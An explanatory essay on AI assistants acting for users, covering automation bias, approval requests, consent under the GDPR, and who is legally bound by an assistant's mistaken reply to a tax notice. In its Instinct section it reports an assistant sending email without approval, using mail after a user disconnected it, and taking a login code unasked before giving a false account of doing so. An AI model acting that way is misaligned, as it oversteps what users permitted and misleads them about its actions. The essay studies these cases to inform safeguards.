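Training doesn't stop people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wished. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions shown to one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician.

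Automation bias doesn't appear in every experiment, though. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks where they had no stake or expertise, while all four that didn't find it used experts doing work that suited them. Maria falls between these groups. She has $2,775 at stake, which should make her more careful than someone paid to label data, but she isn't a tax expert.

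### Making people think first

One possible remedy is to interrupt people before they accept an answer, using what researchers call "cognitive forcing functions". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these to fields such as medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and requiring doctors to consider another diagnosis before settling on one. An assistant could ask Maria what she paid for her shares before showing her the draft.

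*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the mixed evidence. In experiments with single decisions, forcing people to commit to a judgment first reduced automation bias more reliably than explaining the AI's answer. But three such interventions failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task without help.

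A link to the exact line of her brokerage statement would therefore help Maria more than three paragraphs about why the assistant is confident. She can compare two numbers in a few seconds, but the paragraphs could be persuasive and wrong.

The forcing functions that reduce overreliance most also tend to annoy people most, so users may look for a way to turn them off. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checking can "become ceremonial" or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. If Maria vaguely remembers paying $15,000 and types that in, she may distrust the correct figure of $18,500.

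### When checking is worth its cost

Careful review of everything would use up much of the time the assistant saves. A simple model can help to decide which actions deserve it. Let p be the chance that a reply is wrong, d the chance that the user catches the mistake, and L the loss if she doesn't. Checking costs her c in time and effort. It also adds q to the chance of missing the deadline, which would cost her D. Review pays when:

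p × d × L > c + q × D

The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid by checking, and the right side is what checking costs her.

Suppose Maria's assistant proposes to agree to the notice. She hasn't read the draft, so she doesn't know that agreeing would be a mistake. As invented inputs, say the proposal has a 0.03 chance of being wrong, she catches half of such mistakes, and L is the $2,775 in tax she doesn't owe. Her expected benefit from checking is 0.03 × 0.5 × $2,775, or about $42. Checking takes 15 minutes, which costs $5 if her time is worth $20 an hour. The deadline is weeks away, so q is close to zero and she should check.

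By contrast, reviewing a change to an appointment isn't worth her time. The chances of a mistake and of her catching it are the same, but she could lose only $20, so the expected benefit of reviewing is $0.30. Three minutes of her time cost $1. Even if she caught every mistake, the expected benefit would be only $0.60.

The table adds three variations, also with invented inputs.

| Case | What changes | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does review pay? |
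|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to the notice | Nothing | $42 | $5 | Yes |
| Moving an appointment | L is $20, c is $1 | $0.30 | $1 | No |
| Agreeing, with a habituated user | d is 0.05 | $4 | $5 | No |
| Agreeing, with the deadline tomorrow | q is 0.1, D is $50 | $42 | $10 | Yes |
| Answering a notice with a final deadline tomorrow | q is 0.1, D is $2,775 | $42 | $283 | No |

After 50 requests, Anthropic's testers caught roughly 5% of mistakes (d = 0.05). With the other inputs unchanged, review is worth its cost only if Maria catches more than about 6%. But a user who is used to approving requests probably won't spend fifteen minutes on the letter. If Maria taps "approve" after eight seconds, as in Yan's experiment, her time costs about four cents and review is worth its cost again, though it only reduces her expected loss from about $83 to about $79.

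Whether a close deadline justifies skipping Maria's review depends on what happens if it is missed. Agreeing to the CP2000 late does Maria little harm, since she can still accept or contest the tax afterwards, so she should read the draft even on day 29. If missing a deadline would permanently end her rights, a one-in-ten chance of missing it outweighs the benefit of checking. The assistant can usually avoid that choice by asking Maria on day 2. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure also makes people more likely to accept a machine's mistakes.

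The model treats d and L as unrelated, but users in the survey by Mittal and colleagues expected severe failures to be harder to notice, so d may be lowest where L is highest. The model also leaves out correct replies that a user wrongly rejects, although Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected between 8% and 14% of legitimate requests. Nor does it cover a declaration that Maria can't truthfully sign without reading it, whatever her time is worth.

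### Is weak review worse than none?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, which protects the system and the company behind it. Maria could end up in this position if she approves a letter without knowing that the assistant guessed the purchase price, because the provider could then point to her approval.

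Yan's experiment shows how such a record could count against users. In the group with standing rules, the assistant took 148 actions that users hadn't requested, and users had individually approved 133 of them. Anyone reading the log would conclude that the users had chosen nearly everything the assistant did.

The requests may still have helped users. In the model, asking for approval cuts the expected loss slightly, from $83 to $79, even when a habituated user responds with a quick tap.

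Asking for approval leaves users worse off only if it changes who pays for mistakes. If the provider would compensate users for mistakes nobody reviewed but not for mistakes they approved, the habituated user's expected loss would rise from nothing to $79. But if the IRS holds Maria to the reply and nobody compensates her either way, approval helps her slightly, because it gives her a small chance of catching the mistake. The objection is therefore strongest where users would otherwise have a good claim against the provider.

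Weak review could also do harm if people relied on it too much. Maria might stop watching for the IRS's answer because she thinks she checked the letter, and a provider might spend less on preventing mistakes because a person approves everything. The high confidence reported in Dissanayake and colleagues' study makes the first effect plausible, but none of these experiments measured either one.

A provider can also replace the user's approval with an automated check. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that this was often the only alternative to constant requests for approval in commercial agents, and that users might have little or no control over it. In Anthropic's experiment with human testers, its check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those it allowed. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make the check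 the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

That result doesn't carry over easily to Maria's letter. A wrong purchase price is harder to spot than a command that deletes a database, because it looks like any other number. In the design that Anthropic first described, the check received the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so it couldn't distinguish a detail the assistant had found from one it had made up. Anthropic also wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Maria can catch the wrong price by comparing it with her brokerage statement.

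Supporters of human review reply that people would pay attention if assistants asked less often and at better moments. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers partly supports this. But even testers who had seen few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

Yan's experiment is more discouraging. In a third group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left users to decide on only ten, including all seven they hadn't requested. They should have refused most of these ten, but they approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18.

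People may check more carefully after a failure, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure. They caught only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the pattern holds, last month's mistake may not make Maria more careful with this month's letter.

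Improving what each request shows therefore seems more promising than cutting the number of requests. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved far fewer unsafe actions when they could see the original instruction and the steps behind the request. For Maria, the request would show the purchase price beside the line of the brokerage statement it came from, and state plainly that agreeing gives up her challenge in the Tax Court. If the assistant has no statement to show, it should tell her in the request that the price is a guess.

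## What counts as consent to let an assistant act and use personal data?

An approval request covers one action, but most of what an assistant does with Maria's mail depends on what she agreed to earlier, often by pressing a button marked "connect account". Pressing it can give three separate consents: for the assistant to read her data, for the provider to use that data for a given purpose, and for the assistant to act in her name.

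Inside Telecom's *Are AI Assistants Worth Sacrificing Your Personal Data?* reports that when TechCrunch connected Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to a Google account, the browser asked for permission to write emails, view contacts, edit calendars and copy a company's entire employee directory. Some of these permissions let it read data, such as contacts, and others let it act, such as by writing emails. Users generally have to check the provider's terms to learn what the provider may do with the data afterwards.

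### What each consent covers in Maria's mailbox

| Consent | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| To read | The assistant opens the tax notice and searches for the brokerage statement | Whether the provider may keep copies, and whether anyone should reply |
| To use for a purpose | The provider processes both documents to draft an answer | Any other purpose, such as training its models |
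| To act | The assistant sends a reply as Maria | What the reply may say, unless she has set limits |

Giving an assistant access to an account doesn't authorize everything it could do with that access. A neighbour who has a key to water the plants isn't entitled to sell the sofa. Google's software can check whether an assistant has permission to send mail from Maria's account, but not whether Maria wants to agree to $3,000 in tax.

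*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way for an institution to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the specific action. An assistant that uses Maria's login proves none of these things.

How Maria gave permission also affects what she authorised. In a post on Mondaq, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz distinguishes agents that ask for confirmation from those that act on their own once configured. The firm expects this difference to matter a great deal when courts decide what a user authorised. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that even if a user gave an agent access, it wrongs her if it goes beyond what she delegated, for example by also collecting training data for its provider.

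### The complaints about Instinct

Instinct is an invitation-only assistant that people contact by text message or phone. In August and September 2026, it had problems with all three consents.

Claire Vo, an AI product founder, disconnected the AI assistant Instinct from her Google account, and three hours later it summarised her emails. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, the connection was off but Instinct had kept copies of her emails for later searches. The newest stored email dated from before she disconnected. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* reports that the company's terms allow it to keep using data it has already indexed after a user disconnects a service, and to retain that data unless the user follows a deletion procedure. Captain Compliance, which relays testers' posts, reports that the company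 later added a setting for deleting external data.

SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* reports that the terms also gave the company a perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material. Someone who connected her mailbox to get help with a tax letter might not expect the company to train models on that letter.

Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, complained after the assistant Instinct sent an email from her account without her approval. The email was innocuous, but she disconnected the account because she no longer trusted the assistant. According to the AI Incident Database, Spear Street Technology, which operates Instinct, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

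In August, a tester, Anita Kirkovska, reported that Instinct had pulled a sign-up code from email. Business Insider later described a September case in which Instinct took a login code from a user's email without being asked and then gave a false account of what it had done.

Websites send these codes to check that the person signing in controls the mailbox. An assistant that reads the code can pass the check, so permission to read Maria's mail can also let it open other accounts. Limiting the assistant to read-only access wouldn't prevent this. The false account made matters worse, because a user can't object to something she doesn't know about.

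These are individual users' stories, so they don't show how often Instinct did any of this. Instinct was also searching its own copies of Vo's mail and hadn't secretly got back into her mailbox, which is less alarming than her experience first suggests. But she presumably expected "disconnect" to stop the assistant from using her mail, and it only stopped Instinct from receiving new mail.

### Testing a standing permission

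The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK has its own amended version, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, as *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025) notes. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

Providers don't always need consent to process personal data. If Maria asks for a draft, a provider can usually process the notice because it can't perform its contract with her otherwise. Legislators wrote these conditions for personal data, not for permission to send letters in someone's name. The conditions are still a reasonable test of a standing permission, since a wrong letter can harm Maria more than misuse of her email address.

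A standing permission to send email isn't very specific, because it covers both routine and consequential messages. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* gives the example of telling an agent to reschedule every client meeting affected by a new travel policy. That one instruction can set off calendar searches, queries to other systems and outgoing messages, with no human decision at any step.

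Maria's consent can be informed when she gives a permission but no longer be informed a year later, because she doesn't know which notices will arrive and the provider may have given the assistant new tools. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that consent to agents can't be static. It discusses assistants that learn what a user wants and ask only when they depart from the expected path, but leaves open how large a departure should trigger a question. An assistant handling a user's first CP2000 may have no expected path to compare its actions with.

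Under the GDPR, consent is less likely to count as freely given if a company makes a service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Similarly, US regulations generally bar tax preparers from making their services conditional on consent to unrelated uses of a client's return information. The consent must state the purpose, and it lasts one year unless the document sets another period. Under section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code, it is a crime for preparers to knowingly or recklessly use the information for unrelated purposes without consent, with some exceptions. These rules are much stricter than a perpetual licence in an app's terms, but it's unclear whether the provider of a general assistant counts as a tax preparer.

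Maria can easily withdraw a permission if she only has to press a button, but pressing it can't recall a letter the assistant sent yesterday. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that the withdrawal also may not reach another agent if the assistant has passed part of the job to it.

Zhang and Xu define a user's right to delegate in similar terms. The delegation must be revocable and limited to what the user has authorised and was already entitled to do, and the assistant represents the account holder without replacing her. But their definition does not require her to understand what she has delegated, so Maria could meet all their conditions by pressing "always allow" without reading the screen.

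### Agreeing to a reply that doesn't exist yet

People already consent to things they can't fully foresee. A UK customer who sets up a Direct Debit lets her electricity company take a different amount each month, but the company must tell her about changes beforehand, and her bank must refund her if there is an error. A client who tells her solicitor to "deal with it" is protected by the solicitor's professional duties. Consent can therefore cover unknown details if the person knows roughly what she is agreeing to and has some protection if something goes wrong.

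"Deal with my post" gives Maria neither. It could mean agreeing to the $3,000, disputing it or filing the notice away, and she couldn't have chosen between these before she knew about the notice. A provider might argue that she accepted this uncertainty by giving such a broad instruction, and to some extent she did, but she was probably thinking of newsletters and delivery notes.

"Ask for an extension when a tax deadline is under ten days away" is a much better rule. If the notice is dated 1 March and the deadline is 31 March, the rule takes effect on 22 March, after Maria has had three weeks to reply herself. She could also write the message in advance, with blanks for the notice number and date, so that she would know almost exactly what the assistant would send.

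This rule still needs limits. An assistant might justify the request by saying Maria needs time to raise the money, which suggests she agrees she owes the tax. It might also apply the rule to the 90-day Tax Court deadline, which the IRS can't extend, and leave Maria thinking she had more time.

An instruction such as "send the IRS any record it asks for" is harder to judge because Maria knows what sort of reply she is permitting but not how much it will disclose. Adding "only the pages about the transaction in question" would give her a better idea, but she would be relying on the assistant to pick the right pages.

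No advance rule can cover a declaration that Maria has to examine before she signs it.

### Who is responsible for the data

The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf. The assistant is neither, and February 2026 guidance from the Spanish data-protection authority, the AEPD, treats an AI agent as a technical means of processing data. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that responsibility stays with whoever deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means of the processing.

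The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, takes the same view in its 2026 report on agentic AI. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, it writes that organisations remain responsible even if they try to blame the agent for errors. The ICO describes these reports as early thinking, not guidance or formal regulatory expectations. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is formal guidance, but it addresses controllers and processors that decide to use AI agents. Neither document is mainly about a private person answering her own mail.

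Maria herself is probably exempt from the GDPR, which doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity" and lists correspondence as an example in its introductory text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the EU's regulators together, recently addressed the limits of this exemption in a statement on smart glasses. According to Europrivacy, the statement treats recording friends and family as private, but treats the user as a controller if they post the recording on a public social media account or use the glasses for professional or political purposes. By analogy, Maria is exempt when an assistant answers a letter about her own shares, but probably not when it answers customers of a business she runs.

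Her exemption doesn't extend to the provider. The GDPR's introductory text states that the law applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. A provider that decides to keep Maria's emails or train on them is a controller for those purposes. It might argue that it is only a processor when it drafts her reply, because it is following her instructions, but that argument gets weaker as assistants decide for themselves what to look up. Iglesias notes in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that these roles need specific analysis when the agent is another company's service.

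The main exception is an assistant that Maria runs on her own computer. If no outside company receives her data, there may be no controller with duties under the GDPR. That is good for her privacy, but it leaves her without a company to complain to.

Controllers have to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. The ICO worries that companies will define purposes so broadly that they cover anything an agent might do, and it rejects giving agents data just because it might be useful later. Some people the ICO consulted wanted users to expand access gradually as an assistant proved reliable. Others preferred to give it wide access from the start, because it performs better with more context. An assistant does need access to a user's files to find a ten-year-old brokerage statement in them, but it could search them without keeping a permanent copy of everything.

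### Sensitive letters and other people's data

Official letters often contain what the GDPR calls special category data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. A benefit decision may describe an illness, and a German tax assessment can reveal someone's religion because members of some churches pay church tax. Companies need an additional legal ground to process such data, which for a consumer service is usually explicit consent.

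The ICO expects explicit consent to be difficult to obtain unless people have a genuine choice. They might have one if, for example, an assistant works properly without the sensitive data but offers more personal help with it. Maria can't easily make that choice letter by letter, because the assistant has to read a letter to find out whether it is sensitive. Another ground covers processing necessary for legal claims, which might allow a provider to help with an objection to a benefit decision but wouldn't allow it to train a model on the diagnosis.

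Maria also can't consent for the other people whose data is in her mailbox. The provider might process their ordinary messages on the ground that it has a legitimate interest in running its service. That ground isn't enough for health data, such as an email from Maria's sister about a cancer diagnosis, and none of the other grounds fits well. The provider is also normally supposed to tell people that it holds their data, but the GDPR makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, as writing to everyone who has ever emailed Maria would.

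Email companies have stored other people's secrets for decades, but an assistant can also combine the sister's message with other information and repeat it. If an insurer asked Maria about her family's medical history, an assistant filling in the form might disclose the diagnosis. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists bystander consent among the unresolved questions.

### Does Article 22 protect Maria from her own assistant?

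Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. At first, this seems to forbid assistants from taking consequential actions for their users without review. For example, an assistant that agrees to $3,000 in tax on Maria's behalf has made an automated decision with legal effects for her.

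But Article 22 was designed for organisations that decide things about people, such as a bank that refuses a loan. It requires the bank to let the applicant give her side, challenge the result and ask for a human to intervene. When the assistant works for Maria, she is the human who could intervene, and she has chosen not to. If a tax office used software to reject her reply automatically, the article could apply to that office.

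Someone could still argue that it applies to the provider. The text doesn't require the decision to come from an institution, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score on which a lender relied heavily. According to Inside Privacy, the AEPD focuses on the effects of a decision and on whether a person meaningfully intervened. A provider that lost this argument could try to rely on an exception for explicit consent, but "deal with my post" almost certainly wasn't explicit consent to agree to $3,000.

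The UK relaxed its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there can make significant decisions automatically in more cases if they provide safeguards, though the limits are tighter for sensitive data. Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* reports that the ICO planned to consult on new guidance about automated decisions later in 2026.

### Users who can't easily review or consent

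Suppose Maria's father lives in England and has dementia. He struggles to deal with his mail and has missed several deadlines, so an assistant could help him a great deal. But his dementia also makes him less able to check its work or understand what he has permitted.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person with dementia may still be able to consent. The Act presumes that adults have capacity and tests it separately for each decision. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Someone might well be able to agree to an assistant reading their letters aloud, but not to it giving up their right of appeal.

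A lasting power of attorney is the closest thing English law has to a valid open-ended instruction such as "deal with my post". It lets one person (the donor) authorise another (the attorney) to make decisions the donor can't foresee. It also has safeguards that an assistant's standing permission lacks, since a user may grant that permission with only a tap. The donor must make the power of attorney while they still have capacity, and an independent person has to certify that the donor understands it and isn't under pressure. The Office of the Public Guardian must register it before anyone uses it. The attorney has to act in the donor's best interests, and a court can remove an attorney who doesn't.

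The two also differ in what happens when he gets worse. A lasting power of attorney is meant to continue after he loses capacity, whereas an ordinary legal agent's authority normally ends at that point. An assistant can't reliably notice the change, so it could keep sending letters under a permission he gave two years earlier and can't withdraw because he no longer remembers it.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* compares an AI agent to a surrogate who makes decisions for a patient. On this view, blocking the surrogate blocks the patient's authority. The comparison is a good argument for letting the father's assistant into his accounts, but a weaker one for letting it decide what to send, because a surrogate is a person who can notice his own confusion and be held responsible for a bad decision.

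Maria could become his attorney and use an assistant to sort his letters and draft replies. But an attorney generally can't delegate her decisions unless the power of attorney allows it, so she would have to review anything consequential. Neither having his password nor being his daughter would give her authority to act for him. Benefits often need a separate arrangement. The Department for Work and Pensions can name an "appointee" to manage a claim, while the US Social Security Administration uses a "representative payee" and doesn't accept a power of attorney instead.

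Banning assistants for people in the father's position would leave many of them with unopened letters. A safer arrangement is for the assistant to read the mail, warn Maria about deadlines and perhaps ask for more time. He shouldn't have to set this up alone. The ICO doubts that members of the public can govern agents without help, even if they don't have his difficulty, and it expects suppliers to make sure their systems suit the people who use them.

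People with limited literacy need different help. Someone who can't read an official letter may understand the decision once another person explains it, and the Mental Capacity Act requires explanations in a form that suits the person. But if she relies on the assistant to explain the notice, she will hear its misreading repeated in simpler words. A relative or an adviser could compare the reply with the notice for her. If nobody is available, ordinary text-to-speech software can read both aloud word for word, so she at least hears what the tax office wrote and what it will receive.

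## Who is bound by a wrong reply, and who pays for it?

The IRS may treat a reply as Maria's even if she never validly consented to it. Suppose her assistant mistakes the CP2000 for a bill, ticks the agreement box, adds her signature and uploads the form before she has read it. The IRS then charges her $3,000 in tax instead of $225. The reply probably binds her, and most of the rules that might make someone else pay the extra $2,775 don't apply to her case.

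### Why the reply counts as hers

Attribution is the legal rule that determines whose act a message or transaction counts as. When one person acts for another, agency law supplies the rule. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. An assistant isn't a person and can't agree in this sense, so the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains.

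This takes away a defence that Maria would otherwise have. If her brother signed the form without permission, she could argue that he lacked authority, and she would usually win unless she had led the IRS to believe he had it. That argument is much harder to make about a tool. She also loses a person to sue, because software has no legal duties to her, unlike a brother acting as her legal agent.

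The company that provides the assistant is a legal person, so it could in principle be Maria's legal agent. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring tools had acted as the employer's agent. But Maria would have to show that her provider agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. The provider would probably answer that it only supplied software.

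The main US statute on attribution is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. The Act confusingly calls software that acts without human review an "electronic agent", but the official comments make clear that the software is a tool whose acts count as its user's. Another section allows such software to make a contract even if nobody knew what it was doing.

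The comments give the example of a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. The order belongs to the owner, just as it would if she had typed her name on it. Maria's case is similar, but the owner chose the rule her computer follows and so knows roughly what it will order, whereas Maria never set a rule about tax notices. The comments also attribute a record to the person "operating or programing the machine", but with an assistant those are different people. A court would probably attribute the reply to Maria, because she gave the assistant its task and stood to benefit, though the drafters weren't thinking about this kind of system.

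Attribution also doesn't determine a message's legal effect, which depends on the circumstances and on other law. The user can still try to prove fraud or forgery, though prompt injection makes this difficult. A login normally helps to show that no hacker sent the message, but in a prompt injection attack the assistant uses Maria's genuine login and the attacker never touches it. A court could compare the result to a forged letter or to a faulty tool that Maria was using, and the Act doesn't specify which comparison is right.

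The Act is state law and applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, so it fits an email to Maria's landlord better than a form for the IRS. Under federal tax law (section 6064 of the Internal Revenue Code), a person's name signed on a document is enough evidence that she signed it, unless she shows otherwise.

If Maria could show otherwise, the IRS would have no valid consent to the tax, and she could generally still take the dispute to the Tax Court. Proving that she never looked at the form would not be enough, because she connected the assistant and told it to deal with her post. An earlier instruction never to sign anything would help her, as would objecting as soon as she found out.

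European courts have reached similar results without a special statute. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a dispute about a flight booked through an airline's automated system that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system. As early as 1971, England's Court of Appeal treated a car park's ticket machine as making its owner's offer.

### When the software makes the mistake

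Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people undo some electronic mistakes. Suppose Maria means to order one phone charger, types 10, and the shop's website takes the order without a confirmation screen. She can cancel if she promptly reports the mistake, follows the shop's reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms. The rule is still law in states such as Vermont (Vermont General Assembly, *Effect of change or error*).

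This right doesn't apply if Maria's assistant orders the 10 chargers, because it covers mistakes that an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's software. It is meant to encourage businesses to add a confirmation screen, since a customer may not be able to reach a person before the goods ship. The comments class a mistake by the software itself as a "system error" and leave it mostly to the ordinary law of mistake. The right could even work against Maria, since a private seller who mistypes a price while dealing with her assistant may be able to cancel the sale if the assistant gives him no chance to correct it.

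The ordinary law of mistake is less generous. When only one party made a serious mistake, she can usually escape the contract only if she didn't carry the risk of that mistake, and either the other party had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A shop that receives a household order for 1,000 chargers has reason to suspect a mistake, but a landlord who receives a clear email ending a lease doesn't. Maria may also carry the risk, because she knew she hadn't read what the assistant was sending.

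The UN Commission on International Trade Law dealt with this problem more directly in its newer Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide as UNCITRAL (2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the two sides can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it, even if the result was unexpected. The guide lists facts that can help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Maria deployed the assistant and expected to benefit. The provider controls many of the settings, but the guide focuses on the person using the system even when an outside company operates it.

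Under Article 8, the other side can't hold the user to an action if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and they knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Countries can leave this article out, because some of the people who worked on the law thought existing contract rules were enough.

Sebastian Heyneman, whose assistant agreed to a sponsorship at Davos that he couldn't afford, might pass the first half of this test. But Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which made the assistant, told CBS News (*AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*) that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions, which makes the outcome look more foreseeable. Heyneman would have more trouble with the second half, because the assistant negotiated so fluently that the other side may have had no reason to think he knew nothing about the deal.

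Maria would do worse. Her reply to the IRS isn't a contract, so the Model Law wouldn't cover it. Even if a court borrowed the law's test, she would struggle to meet it, because providers warn that assistants make mistakes and a signed agreement form wouldn't look odd to an examiner. Under Article 10, using an automated system also doesn't by itself excuse a failure to obey the law.

The drafters also considered a rule for deciding what a user "knows" or "intends" when her system acts alone, but they dropped it and left the matter to judges. So the Model Law wouldn't help a court decide whether Maria knowingly made a false statement in a letter she never read.

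### Blaming an adviser or a program

Taxpayers have often tried to avoid penalties by blaming the person who was supposed to file for them. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Boyle* (1985). Robert Boyle was handling his mother's estate and hired a lawyer to file its tax return. He supplied the records and called several times to check on progress, and the lawyer assured him the return would be on time. But the lawyer's office had left the deadline off its calendar, and the lawyer filed the return three months late. The IRS charged the estate a $17,124.45 penalty.

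The Court upheld the penalty. It accepted that Boyle's trust in the lawyer might have been reasonable as between the two of them, but held that this didn't excuse him from his own duty to the government. Anyone can find out when a return is due and make sure it goes in. The Court wanted a clear rule because the IRS has to monitor millions of taxpayers and can't investigate every late filer's arrangements.

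The Court treated advice about the law differently. If an accountant or lawyer tells a client that she doesn't owe a tax, she can reasonably rely on that, because most people couldn't spot an expert's mistake and shouldn't have to pay for a second opinion. The Court also left open the possibility of excusing people who are ill or otherwise unable to look after their affairs. If Maria missed a filing date while she was in hospital, her illness might excuse her, but the assistant's failure wouldn't.

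A federal appeals court ruled in Lee v. United States that the rule also applies to returns filed electronically. The opinion, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Boyle Rule Applies to E-Filed Returns* (2023), concerns Wayne Lee, a surgeon in Florida. His accountant prepared returns for 2014, 2015 and 2016. Lee reviewed each one and signed a form authorising the accountant to file it electronically, but the accountant filed none of them. Lee found out when an IRS agent visited his office in December 2018. By then it was too late to claim a credit for $288,409 he had overpaid for 2014, and he also owed more than $70,000 in penalties.

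Lee argued that he had done everything he could. The judges answered that authorising someone to file isn't the same as filing, and that an electronic return doesn't count as filed until the IRS acknowledges accepting it. The accountant might owe Lee compensation, they said, but that didn't reduce what Lee owed the IRS. Lee had already sued the accountant and settled. The ruling was the first federal appeals decision on the question (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024), so courts elsewhere in the country could still disagree.

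There is no separate penalty for answering a CP2000 late, so these cases don't apply directly to Maria's reply, but they would apply to her next tax return. The penalty for filing a return late is 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25%. If she owed $2,000 and her assistant told her it had filed the return when it hadn't, a six-week delay would cost her $200 plus interest. An accountant's false assurance wouldn't have excused Lee, and an assistant's probably wouldn't excuse her. She can protect herself by asking for the IRS acknowledgment instead of accepting the assistant's word.

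When a figure is wrong, the IRS can add 20% to the tax underpayment for negligence or for a "substantial understatement", which a case reproduced by Tax Notes defines as one above $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. Maria's $225 is far below that, but a negligence penalty would add $45. If the notice proposed the same penalty on the full $3,000, agreeing to the penalty would cost her $600. Taxpayers have a different defence against these penalties, which is to show that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Some have tried to do this by blaming TurboTax, a popular program for preparing returns.

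Taxpayers who blamed software for their errors have mostly failed in court. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects “Geithner Defense”* (2010) describes a case in which the court found that a couple's errors didn't come from a flaw in the program. The judge repeated a line from an earlier case: "Tax preparation software is only as good as the information one inputs into it." The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* reports that the court used the same line in 2017 against a man named Bulakites, who couldn't document a loss he had claimed.

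The Busches had a more sympathetic story. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest mistakes happen but a two million dollar difference in mortgage interest* describes how they typed in mortgage interest of $21,201.25, and the program dropped the decimal point and recorded $2,120,125. They accepted the extra tax and disputed only the penalty. In the opinion reproduced in Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense*, the judge agreed that honest mistakes happen and don't always deserve a penalty. But the deduction was 100 times too large, and the couple would have seen that if they had checked the return.

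One taxpayer, Kurt Olsen, did avoid a penalty of $1,859, though he still had to pay the $9,297 in tax, according to The Progressive Accountant's *Man Blaming TurboTax Beats IRS*. He had bought an upgraded version of his tax program to handle his wife's income from a trust, but he entered one item wrongly. The Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Olsen v. Comr., T.C. Sum. Op. 2011-131* explains that the court saw this as an isolated mistake on an unfamiliar form, on which he had correctly reported where the income came from. The decision isn't a precedent for other cases.

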